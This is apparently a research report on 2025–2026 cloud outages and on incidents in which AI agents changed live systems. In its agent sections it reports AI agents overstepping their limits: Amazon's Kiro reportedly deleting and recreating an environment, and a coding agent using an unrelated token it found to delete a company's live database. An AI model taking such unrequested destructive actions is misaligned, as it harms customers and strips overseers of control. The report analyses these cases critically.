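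When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It fits the description of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after its cause had gone. AWS had no established recovery procedure, and engineers tried several other fixes before they throttled incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected hosts, which cleared the queues. The manager had all its leases back by 5:28 AM, 183 minutes after the DNS repair, so the collapse in EC2 took longer to fix than the DNS fault.

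Network Manager, the subsystem that sends each new virtual server its network configuration, then had hours of postponed changes to distribute. By 6:21 AM it was falling behind, and new servers were starting without the connections they needed. It caught up at 10:36 AM.

Health checks turned this delay into a loss of working capacity. The health-check system for AWS's network load balancers brought new virtual servers into service before their network configuration had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system removed the affected machines from DNS, then put them back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes added so much work that the health-check system slowed down, and the delayed checks triggered automatic failover away from entire availability zones. Applications without enough capacity in their other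 zones had connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, 164 minutes later, engineers disabled the automatic failover, which returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended the errors. AWS does not say what they tried or considered in the meantime. Disabling failover is also risky, because if a zone really fails, a person has to move the traffic. The engineers left it off for about four and a half hours.

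Other automation worsened the outage in smaller ways. After health checks failed, automation terminated servers belonging to Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, at a time when EC2 could not reliably start replacements. In the Redshift data warehouse, software tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, so the affected clusters remained unusable. Operators did not finish restoring them until 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the DNS record became empty.

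AWS's support site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases, even though it had moved to another region as designed. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid data, which is harder to plan for than no response.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, adjust throttling to the length of the queue, and add a test of EC2's lease recovery. Its existing tests covered operation at large scale, but the collapse occurred during recovery.

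### Microsoft 365, November 2026: traffic moves onto servers with the same defect

The AWS outage began with a fault in one region's DNS record. In November 2026, a software defect affected Microsoft 365's network gateways, and automatic redistribution of traffic spread the effects worldwide. These gateways are servers that accept users' connections and pass them to services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service, and peak demand in North America. Microsoft considers that combination within normal operating limits and says it would have been harmless without the defect.

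The defect had been in place since July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that it came from a fix made for the gateways. Microsoft deployed the fix in stages over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But under certain loads, the fix caused lock contention, in which threads of a program wait for a shared resource that only one thread can use at a time. The waiting could build up until a server stopped responding, and it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had used different traffic and concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

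Staged deployment could not catch this defect either. It detects a bad change only if the change causes visible problems on the first few servers, and this defect caused none on any server until the load was high enough.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes a routing problem in the eastern United States that caused timeouts in Teams. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, software automatically moved Teams traffic to a gateway system that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of that system's capacity was out of service, which alone would have raised the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and the Teams traffic increased it further.

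American demand then rose towards its daily peak, and gateway servers began to stop responding. The traffic-management software redirected their users to the servers that were still working, but these had the same defect and failed too under the heavier load. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. If demand had stayed constant and the servers were equal in size, each remaining server would have had more than five times its usual load.

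According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026), Microsoft had divided the gateways into thousands of capacity units grouped by region, with barriers intended to keep a cascade inside one region. A separate problem stopped the barriers from working, and once North America had run out of capacity, the software sent its traffic to other regions.

Sources disagree about which servers the 80% figure covers. Lamanna's summary of the preliminary findings applied it to servers "across our fleet". According to IBTimes UK and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the final report applied it to servers in North America. The final report is the better source because Microsoft issued it to replace the preliminary one. The outage was worldwide in either case, but the North American figure does not show how many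 gateways failed elsewhere.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time from start of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the shared gateway | 15 h 13 min before |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Impact begins | 0 |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft concludes that the problem is missing servers and not a surge in traffic | 3 h |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity | 15 h |
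| 13 November, 16:10 | Impact ends | 23 h 50 min |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved | 35 h 55 min |

### Why Microsoft could not simply roll back

Operators usually suspect the most recent change first, but the faulty one was months old. Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse it. Engineers had to find the defect and then prepare a new update that restored the earlier code for handling connections.

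Restarting the servers without that update did not help. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they returned, and they stopped responding again. Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade*, an aggregator's summary of the preliminary report, adds that the company's automated recovery was not designed for such a widespread failure. Engineers spent the night trying new health checks, restarts, traffic blocking and extra capacity.

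According to El Cronista, once the update was ready, engineers still had to take each server out of service, restart it from its failed state, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. They worked through the servers in groups. The impact ended almost nine hours after the first successful mitigation.

Failover also helped some services recover that day. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved their traffic to the other gateway system and recovered earlier, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online could not do this, so email was disrupted longest. Automatic redirection caused much of the spread by sending traffic to servers with the same defect, but it helped several services because the servers that received their traffic did not have it.

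*Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, describes problems with the response, drawing on internal memos written after the outage. Amanda Silver, the vice-president who oversees the core of Microsoft 365, wrote that engineers had worked in a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to maintain a shared understanding of their theories and decisions, because diagnostic data was scattered across separate tracking systems. Her memo also quotes Lamanna's remark that the affected component had seen "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". High-reliability researchers would treat such failures as warnings. The remark is not evidence that any of the earlier failures had the same cause, since the defect dated only from July.

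Microsoft now plans to shed load, divide its traffic geographically and recover faster. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) also reports plans for smaller failure zones and a change in how Teams responds to failures. The company intends to use AI agents to help engineers read health data, and it aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. It has a separate target of one hour for urgent security fixes, from detection to safe deployment everywhere. In another recent incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems. Faster deployment would leave less time to notice a faulty fix.

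### Configuration that reaches every region within minutes

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure all had outages in 2025 in which a bad configuration reached much of the world before anyone could stop it. Companies often release new code in stages but distribute the configuration data that controls it much faster.

According to Google's incident report, its outage of 12 June 2025 stemmed from a new kind of quota check added two weeks earlier to Service Control, the software that authorises requests to Google Cloud's services. Google released the code region by region and saw no problem, because the new check ran only when a certain kind of policy existed. On 12 June such a policy entered the database with some fields left blank. Unlike the code, the policy reached every region within seconds, because the database copied it automatically. The new code could not handle the blank fields, and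 Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built an off switch for that part of the code, and within 40 minutes of the start they had used it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together, with no random delay between attempts to spread out the load, and overloaded the database they all depended on. As at AWS, the recovery itself caused the overload. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

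Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications through Microsoft's worldwide network, failed on 29 October 2025. According to the company's preliminary review, as covered in CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, the impact lasted from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 UTC the next day. Microsoft traced the failure to an inadvertent configuration change that prevented many of the network's nodes from loading properly. Its checks should have blocked the change, but a software defect let the deployment bypass them. As nodes dropped out, traffic spread unevenly across the healthy ones, which widened the disruption. Engineers blocked further configuration changes, restored the last configuration known to work and brought nodes back gradually to avoid another overload.

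Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had two such outages within three weeks. The one on 18 November 2025 involved a machine-learning model that identifies automated visitors, though its predictions did not cause the failure. The model relies on a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider. Software regenerated this file every five minutes and distributed it across the network to keep up with new attacks. A change to database permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The software that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

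According to Cloudflare, the fault was hard to diagnose because it was intermittent. The permission change had reached only part of the database cluster, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network recovered and failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and inserted an older one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

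On 5 December, Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the main change gradually. When an internal testing tool proved incompatible with the change, engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of the company's software. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Cloudflare had already started reviewing the fast distribution system after the November outage.

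Fast distribution is useful in all these systems. Firewall rules must arrive quickly to stop current attacks, and a quick global off switch ended Google's crashes. But the receiving software needs to keep working when it gets bad data, for instance by rejecting an oversized file and continuing to use the previous one. That would have contained Cloudflare's November failure even with fast distribution. Gradual release alone is not enough because the early stages may never meet the conditions that cause the failure, as happened with Google's unused code and Microsoft's July defect.

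### Other outages in 2026

Some automation makes a correct change in too many places. *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug*, by the IT services company PGH Networks, relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer that a flaw in the software handling Microsoft's network maintenance requests withdrew routes from far more devices than the maintenance required. The loss of routes disrupted Azure and Microsoft 365. A University of Toronto notice of 24 July, *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026), records that Microsoft rerouted traffic and reverted a networking change. It may describe the same outage but does not mention the maintenance software. The Stack (2026) found two more automatic actions among the causes in Azure's recent incident reviews: an unintended rotation of security keys and an unexpected power-off.

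Several organisations had outages within days of Microsoft's in November. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine, including Microsoft's. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds saturated a telecommunications network at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grounded flights nationwide. The working hypothesis was that a newly installed router had triggered the problem. At Workday, which runs payroll and personnel software, services at the disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left inconsistent data. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) also mentions problems at AWS that month but gives no details, and AWS is not on Hochstein's list.

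AI may have contributed indirectly to this cluster. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* argues that AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that companies must install far more fixes, each of which can break something. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier. However, the evidence linking this increase to these particular outages is weak. Hochstein found that reports explicitly mentioned vulnerability patching in only one of the nine, a slowdown on the US National Security Agency's internal network. Microsoft's July change was also a fix, though Lamanna's summary does not identify it as a security patch.

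### What company reports can and cannot establish

Only the companies could have supplied most of these details. Nobody outside AWS, for example, could have reconstructed the order in which two Enactors wrote to a record. Readers can check a published sequence for consistency, and engineers elsewhere can look for the same flaw in their own systems.

Outsiders can check some of the effects. In *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, Kehoe (2026) used data from Downdetector, a site owned by his employer, Ookla, where people report service failures. US reports of the Microsoft outage began to climb at about 17:30 UTC and peaked at 18:25, which fits Microsoft's account of a cascade that started at 16:20 and took almost two hours. Worldwide, hourly reports stayed at or above 20% of their peak for roughly 20 hours. Ookla's separate measurements of network delay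 did not change, which supports Microsoft's claim that the fault was inside its own platform. User reports can mislead, however. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because messages to Outlook users bounced. This evidence cannot confirm the lock contention, or that AI had no part in the outage.

Explanations also change between versions. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), blogger Michael Tsai's collection of Microsoft's public statements, quotes one that attributed the outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade whose effects surfaced after a recent network change. Days later, the company traced the outage to the July defect. The preliminary report attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. These explanations may be compatible, but someone who read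 only the first would have a different idea of the cause. AWS's summary has a smaller discrepancy. In one place it dates the load-balancer disruption to 2:09 PM, but it also lists the connection errors as resolved at 9:36 AM. The later time is when engineers turned failover back on.

Many outages are never explained this fully. Hochstein could find nothing about how the failures happened at Anthropic, United Airlines or Marriott, and Workday had published no report. After one Microsoft 365 outage, Microsoft released its full findings to customers through an administration page, while the public got an abridged version on social media. The consultancy site 365Fanatic later posted a copy of the final report (*Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026). A different Microsoft 365 outage was still affecting Exchange Online and three other services on 2 September, after about 48 hours. Messageware,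 a software vendor, found no official explanation for it more precise than an authentication configuration problem. TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* noted that Microsoft had not fully disclosed the cause of another outage.

An outside investigator's report can still be incomplete. The Australian telecom company Telstra hired a consulting firm to review an outage on 8 July 2026 that involved the protocol networks use to synchronise clocks. In *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, Hochstein (2026) found that the firm's public report lacked important details, and he filled the gaps with other sources and his own guesses. Companies tend to explain the technical fault more fully than the decisions around it. AWS does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow, and the confusion in Microsoft's 11 chats became public through memos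 that Reuters reviewed.

Even complete reports on every outage would not show whether automation does more good than harm, because they would omit the outages it prevented. Suppose a company's automatic failover acts 10,000 times in a year. In 9,999 cases it keeps a service running after a hardware fault, and in one it spreads a fault across several regions. The public would read only about that one. To judge the automation, a researcher would need to know how often it acted and how much harm it prevented, and would need an estimate of how people would have handled the same faults by hand. AWS's summary includes none of this information.

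## Incidents in which AI agents changed live systems

Far less is publicly known about outages involving AI agents than about those involving conventional automation. The best-documented cases are an AWS interruption whose cause is disputed, a coding agent's deletion of a database at a small software company, and a week of outages at Amazon's online shop, one of which followed bad advice from an AI tool.

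### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, the tool AWS customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. It became widely known in February 2026, when the Financial Times linked it to Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool that can act on a user's behalf. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

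According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

In a public statement, Amazon rejected this account of the cause, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the event did not affect computing, storage or databases and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence because any developer tool or manual action could have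 caused the same problem.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI assistants. A senior AWS employee told the paper that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon. There is no public account of what the agent changed or which system failed, so the case adds little to what is known about how agents fail.

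### The agent's choice and the engineer's permissions

The newspaper's sources and Amazon both accept that an engineer was using Kiro and had wider access than intended, and Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. They disagree about which of these facts to call the cause. The table shows what would have happened if Kiro had chosen differently or the engineer had had different permissions.

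| | Permissions allow deletion | Permissions block deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **Kiro chooses to delete** | Outage | AWS's access controls refuse the request |
| **Kiro chooses a smaller repair** | No deletion, so no outage from it | No deletion, so no outage from it |

Amazon emphasises the permissions, which it could correct, while the newspaper's sources emphasise that engineers let the agent act alone. If the reported facts are right, both were causes, because changing either would have prevented the outage.

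Amazon's claim of coincidence needs more support than its claim about permissions. AI's involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer working by hand would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. Any tool with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but an ordinary script deletes something only if its author wrote that command, perhaps by mistake, while an agent may delete it when its user asked for something else. Overly broad permissions that had caused no trouble for years could therefore become dangerous once an agent had them.

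There is no public record of what the engineer asked for and approved. If Kiro showed the engineer its plan to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, Amazon's description of the incident as user error is much stronger. If the engineer had turned off the default request for authorisation, Kiro may have chosen and carried out the deletion without anyone seeing it first. The senior employee's remark suggests the second possibility, but it is one anonymous sentence about two incidents. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but has not published it.

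After the December interruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff further training. The Decoder argues that these measures cast doubt on the claim of simple user error, but this inference is weak because a second reviewer is also an ordinary remedy for human mistakes. The new rule does support the report that the change went ahead without a second approval. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that peer review requires staff, and Amazon has been laying off thousands of them.

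### A database deleted in nine seconds

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts, so outsiders know the sequence of events much better than in the AWS case.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found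 one in a file unrelated to its task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know that it also authorised every other command, including deleting live data. The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

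In Railway's version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. He also accepts that the agent chose to delete the volume without being asked. The two versions differ on permissions and backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one that covers a single environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. A token for one environment could have kept a staging task away from live data, but it would not have limited the agent to domain changes, because these tokens restrict where commands apply and not which commands the holder may use.

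Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but Crane also believed that all the recent backups were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's software had made the backups look unavailable when it deleted the volume. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). His original post, read alone, gives the impression that three months of records were permanently lost.

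When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" became the best-known part of the story, but it is poor evidence because a model's later explanation of an action can be plausible yet have little connection to what produced the action. The rules the agent quoted forbid guessing and destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and neither mentions storage volumes. The command and the token are better evidence, and the two companies agree about both even though each had reason to blame the other.

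As in the AWS case, the outage happened only because an agent chose to delete something and its permissions allowed the deletion. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, they had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the request directly, the deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay for programs too.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

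Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted nearly six hours and kept customers from checking out, viewing their accounts or seeing prices. Amazon blamed that outage on a faulty code deployment.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an Amazon briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system. Amazon listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and admitted that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. The reference to AI was deleted from the note before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion, as Fortune (2026) notes.

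In its reply, Amazon said that only one of that week's incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread widely. It has not said whether this incident was the six-hour outage.

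The briefing note and Amazon's count of one could both be accurate. Amazon's count covers a single week, while the pattern in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. "AI-assisted changes" is also a wider category than "AI-written code", since it can include changes that engineers made by hand on an AI tool's advice. The accounts do conflict on approval requirements. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

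According to Amazon, the AI tool in this incident worked as a copilot, and an engineer made the change. Removing an agent's write access would not prevent this kind of failure, because the wrong information reached the live system through the engineer.

Job cuts are another possible explanation for the wider trend. Amazon eliminated about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, while it was pressing staff to use AI tools. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their teams had to handle more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes this. Because the job cuts and the push to use AI overlapped, the timing of the outages alone is not enough to separate their effects.

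### The patching explanation of November 2026

No operator has publicly traced any of the large DNS, routing or cloud outages in the previous section to an AI agent. An AI agent could still have caused an outage whose operator has not published a cause.

*‘It’s not fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that companies and officials played down the idea that AI agents were responsible after the cluster of failures in November 2026. Some officials and security experts instead supported the indirect explanation mentioned earlier, that AI finds software flaws so quickly that organisations rush to fix them before attackers can exploit them, and some of the fixes break their systems. This explanation concerns the pace of change rather than agents acting on live systems, because people or ordinary deployment tools may install all the fixes.

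Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, was the most prominent advocate of the explanation that patching caused the outages. ANI's *Trump Admin Rules Out Cyberattack in Recent Technology Outage Series* quotes him as saying that many institutions were taking systems down to patch them because "these vulnerabilities have been identified". There is good evidence that patching increased. For example, *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. It is harder to show that a particular patch caused a particular outage.

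The explanation fits some of the November cases much better than others. The causes in the table come mainly from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* and Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

| Outage | Stated cause | Fit with the patching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NSA internal network | Patching of PHP, software for running websites | Good, though nobody has said publicly whether AI found the flaw |
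| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug", according to the bank | Possible, since a senator's office blames patches |
| Apple | An internal update | Possible, but Apple did not call it a security update |
| Microsoft 365 | A months-old defect, reduced capacity and shifted traffic | Weak, since Microsoft has not linked the defect to a security patch |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A new router that flooded an older network | Poor, because this was a hardware replacement |
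| Workday | A recovery test that connected to live databases | Poor |

AI's role is unclear even in the National Security Agency (NSA) case. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports Clayton's statement that the outage was linked to patching in PHP, and unnamed sources called that statement broadly correct. Two of them also said that most of the other outages appeared to be linked to efforts "to rapidly patch vulnerabilities with AI". This could mean that AI found the flaws, wrote the fixes or did both.

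The evidence about what caused the bank outages conflicts. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to outages at both the banks and the NSA, and the Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives had told Congress the same. But JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a software bug, and Hindustan Times described a hardware bug in the bank's own equipment.

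Clayton also gave a broader explanation, telling a House committee that the outages were "associated with maintenance and technical changes". This covers the router and the update at Apple, and perhaps Workday's test, but it doesn't imply that AI was involved, because changing live systems has always risked outages. The NSA and bank cases are the only ones that may support the narrower claim that AI-found flaws forced the changes.

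Experts were similarly divided. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that she was "fairly confident" in the patching explanation for most of the outages. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, said nobody had fully explained anything. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures so close together were unlikely to be pure coincidence and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. A general rush to patch could cause more outages without any such link, which would fit Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that the incidents were unrelated. To test this, researchers would need to know how many comparable outages happened in an ordinary week and how many of the November outages followed a security patch.

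Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) confirms that an urgent change to protect customers from a flaw in React triggered the company's outage of December 2025. Cloudflare does not attribute the discovery of the flaw to AI, so the incident shows only that a hurried security change can cause an outage.

Opinions also differ on whether such outages are avoidable. Amit Shah, who founded an AI company, called them "a failure of implementation", because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Brad Smith expects more disruption in the coming months.

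### Rates, comparisons and missing cases

The AWS and PocketOS cases show that an agent with broad permissions can choose a destructive action, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the actions that worked, as it would for automatic failover, and Amazon has not published that count for Kiro.

To compare agents fairly with people, researchers would also have to look at similar tasks, done with similar permissions and review, and measure the length and severity of each outage. Suppose that agents at one company make 10,000 changes and cause two outages, while engineers make 100,000 and cause 30 (all invented figures). The agents' rate is lower, at one in 5,000 compared with about one in 3,300, but they may have handled only the easy changes.

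Another reason for caution about the briefing note's "Gen-AI assisted changes" is that AI tools will be involved in many incidents they did not cause if most engineers use them. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. This concern applies less to the Cost Explorer interruption, in which the tool reportedly chose the deletion itself.

The published cases are not a representative sample. Outsiders know about the Cost Explorer case because employees talked to a newspaper, and about the PocketOS case because its founder wanted publicity. Many companies would prefer to keep such failures private. In *Poll*, Sutter reports regularly hearing from people in different companies and industries about agents that deleted production data or caused outages. He gives no count and readers cannot check the stories, but they suggest that the public record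 is incomplete. But small failures involving AI may be overrepresented in the news compared with human errors of the same size. A 13-hour interruption to a cost-tracking tool in one region would probably have attracted little attention if an engineer had caused it by hand.

Incident databases can spread these distortions. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and the deletion of all backups. But Crane's 30 hours was how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. Railway's offsite copies had also survived.

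## What operators report about AI in live operation

AWS and Microsoft now sell AI operations agents to their cloud customers, and several companies have described the AI they use on their own networks. In most cases, the AI investigates a fault and a person makes the repair. But customers can set Microsoft's agent to act alone, and an engineer in Microsoft's network division has described a system that repairs common network faults without human approval.

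### Agents sold to cloud customers

AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents in a customer's AWS account. It collects telemetry, looks for the cause and drafts a repair plan, and customers can send all of this to AWS support engineers with one click. The public preview ran until 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability*. During the preview, AWS advised customers to grant the agent only read-only permissions, and it still recommends read-only roles for investigations.

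Write access came later and has its own permissions. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), created on 23 June, covers "operator-approved mutations", or changes. An engineer who tried the feature in August reports in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* that the customer must first register a role for DevOps Agent's actions and switch the feature on, and that an operator must then approve every write operation. By this account, the agent holds only the permissions needed for the approved operations while it carries out the plan, even if its role allows more. These controls are much tighter than those reported in the Cost Explorer case, where Kiro had all of an engineer's permissions.

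Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's equivalent, lets the customer choose between two modes. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and waits for a decision, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production systems and critical infrastructure, and it is also the default. Microsoft's *What's New in Azure SRE Agent*, from October 2025, says the agent will not change Azure resources without explicit human approval unless the customer decides otherwise. A demonstration page, also called *Run Modes*, shows a shop's checkout failing because of one wrong setting. In Review mode, the agent offers to reset it and shows buttons to approve or refuse. In Autonomous mode, it resets the value and reports that the checkout works again.

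The mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, and separate permissions determine what it can access. In Autonomous mode, the agent can do anything in Azure that its own account can do. The write commands listed in Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* include restarting an application, resizing a virtual server and creating a role assignment, which gives someone access rights. An agent with permission to create role assignments could widen access well beyond what its owners' intended repairs require.

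If the agent's account lacks a permission, the agent can request temporary use of a user's permissions. Microsoft lets only administrators approve this, but administrators tend to have broad rights, so choosing a read-only account does not firmly limit what the agent can do. The agent can also connect to AWS and Google Cloud. Microsoft starts Google connections with read access, and Google's own permissions still apply if the customer chooses write access. A company that gives one agent write access to two providers loses some of the protection of using both.

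### AI inside the providers' own operations

Cloud providers also use learned models with much narrower powers. A learned autoscaler can only add or remove servers, usually within limits that people have set. Narya, the failure-prediction system, acts without human approval but can take only a limited set of actions.

Operators mostly use language models to advise engineers. At Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, *LogPilot* works out what an alert was designed to detect, finds the logs of the affected requests, groups similar ones and passes a few typical examples to a language model. A diagnosis takes less than a minute and costs $0.074, and engineers decide what to do with it. Microsoft has piloted *Aloha*, an agent that helps engineers find what a batch of failures has in common, and engineers make the decisions there too.

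The best-documented AI system for networks is BiAn at Alibaba Cloud. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical week, software following predefined rules repairs 2,377 anomalies and passes another 202, about 8% of the total, to operators. BiAn helps with those 202 by ranking the devices most likely to be at fault and explaining the ranking, but it makes no changes.

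Alibaba tested BiAn by having extra "shadow" operators use it on live incidents while other operators of similar skill investigated by hand. Operators using BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. This is a better test than comparing one year with the next, because both groups faced the same incidents. However, the on-call team also had to keep affected departments informed, while the shadow operators may have been free to concentrate on the diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that differences between individuals add some noise.

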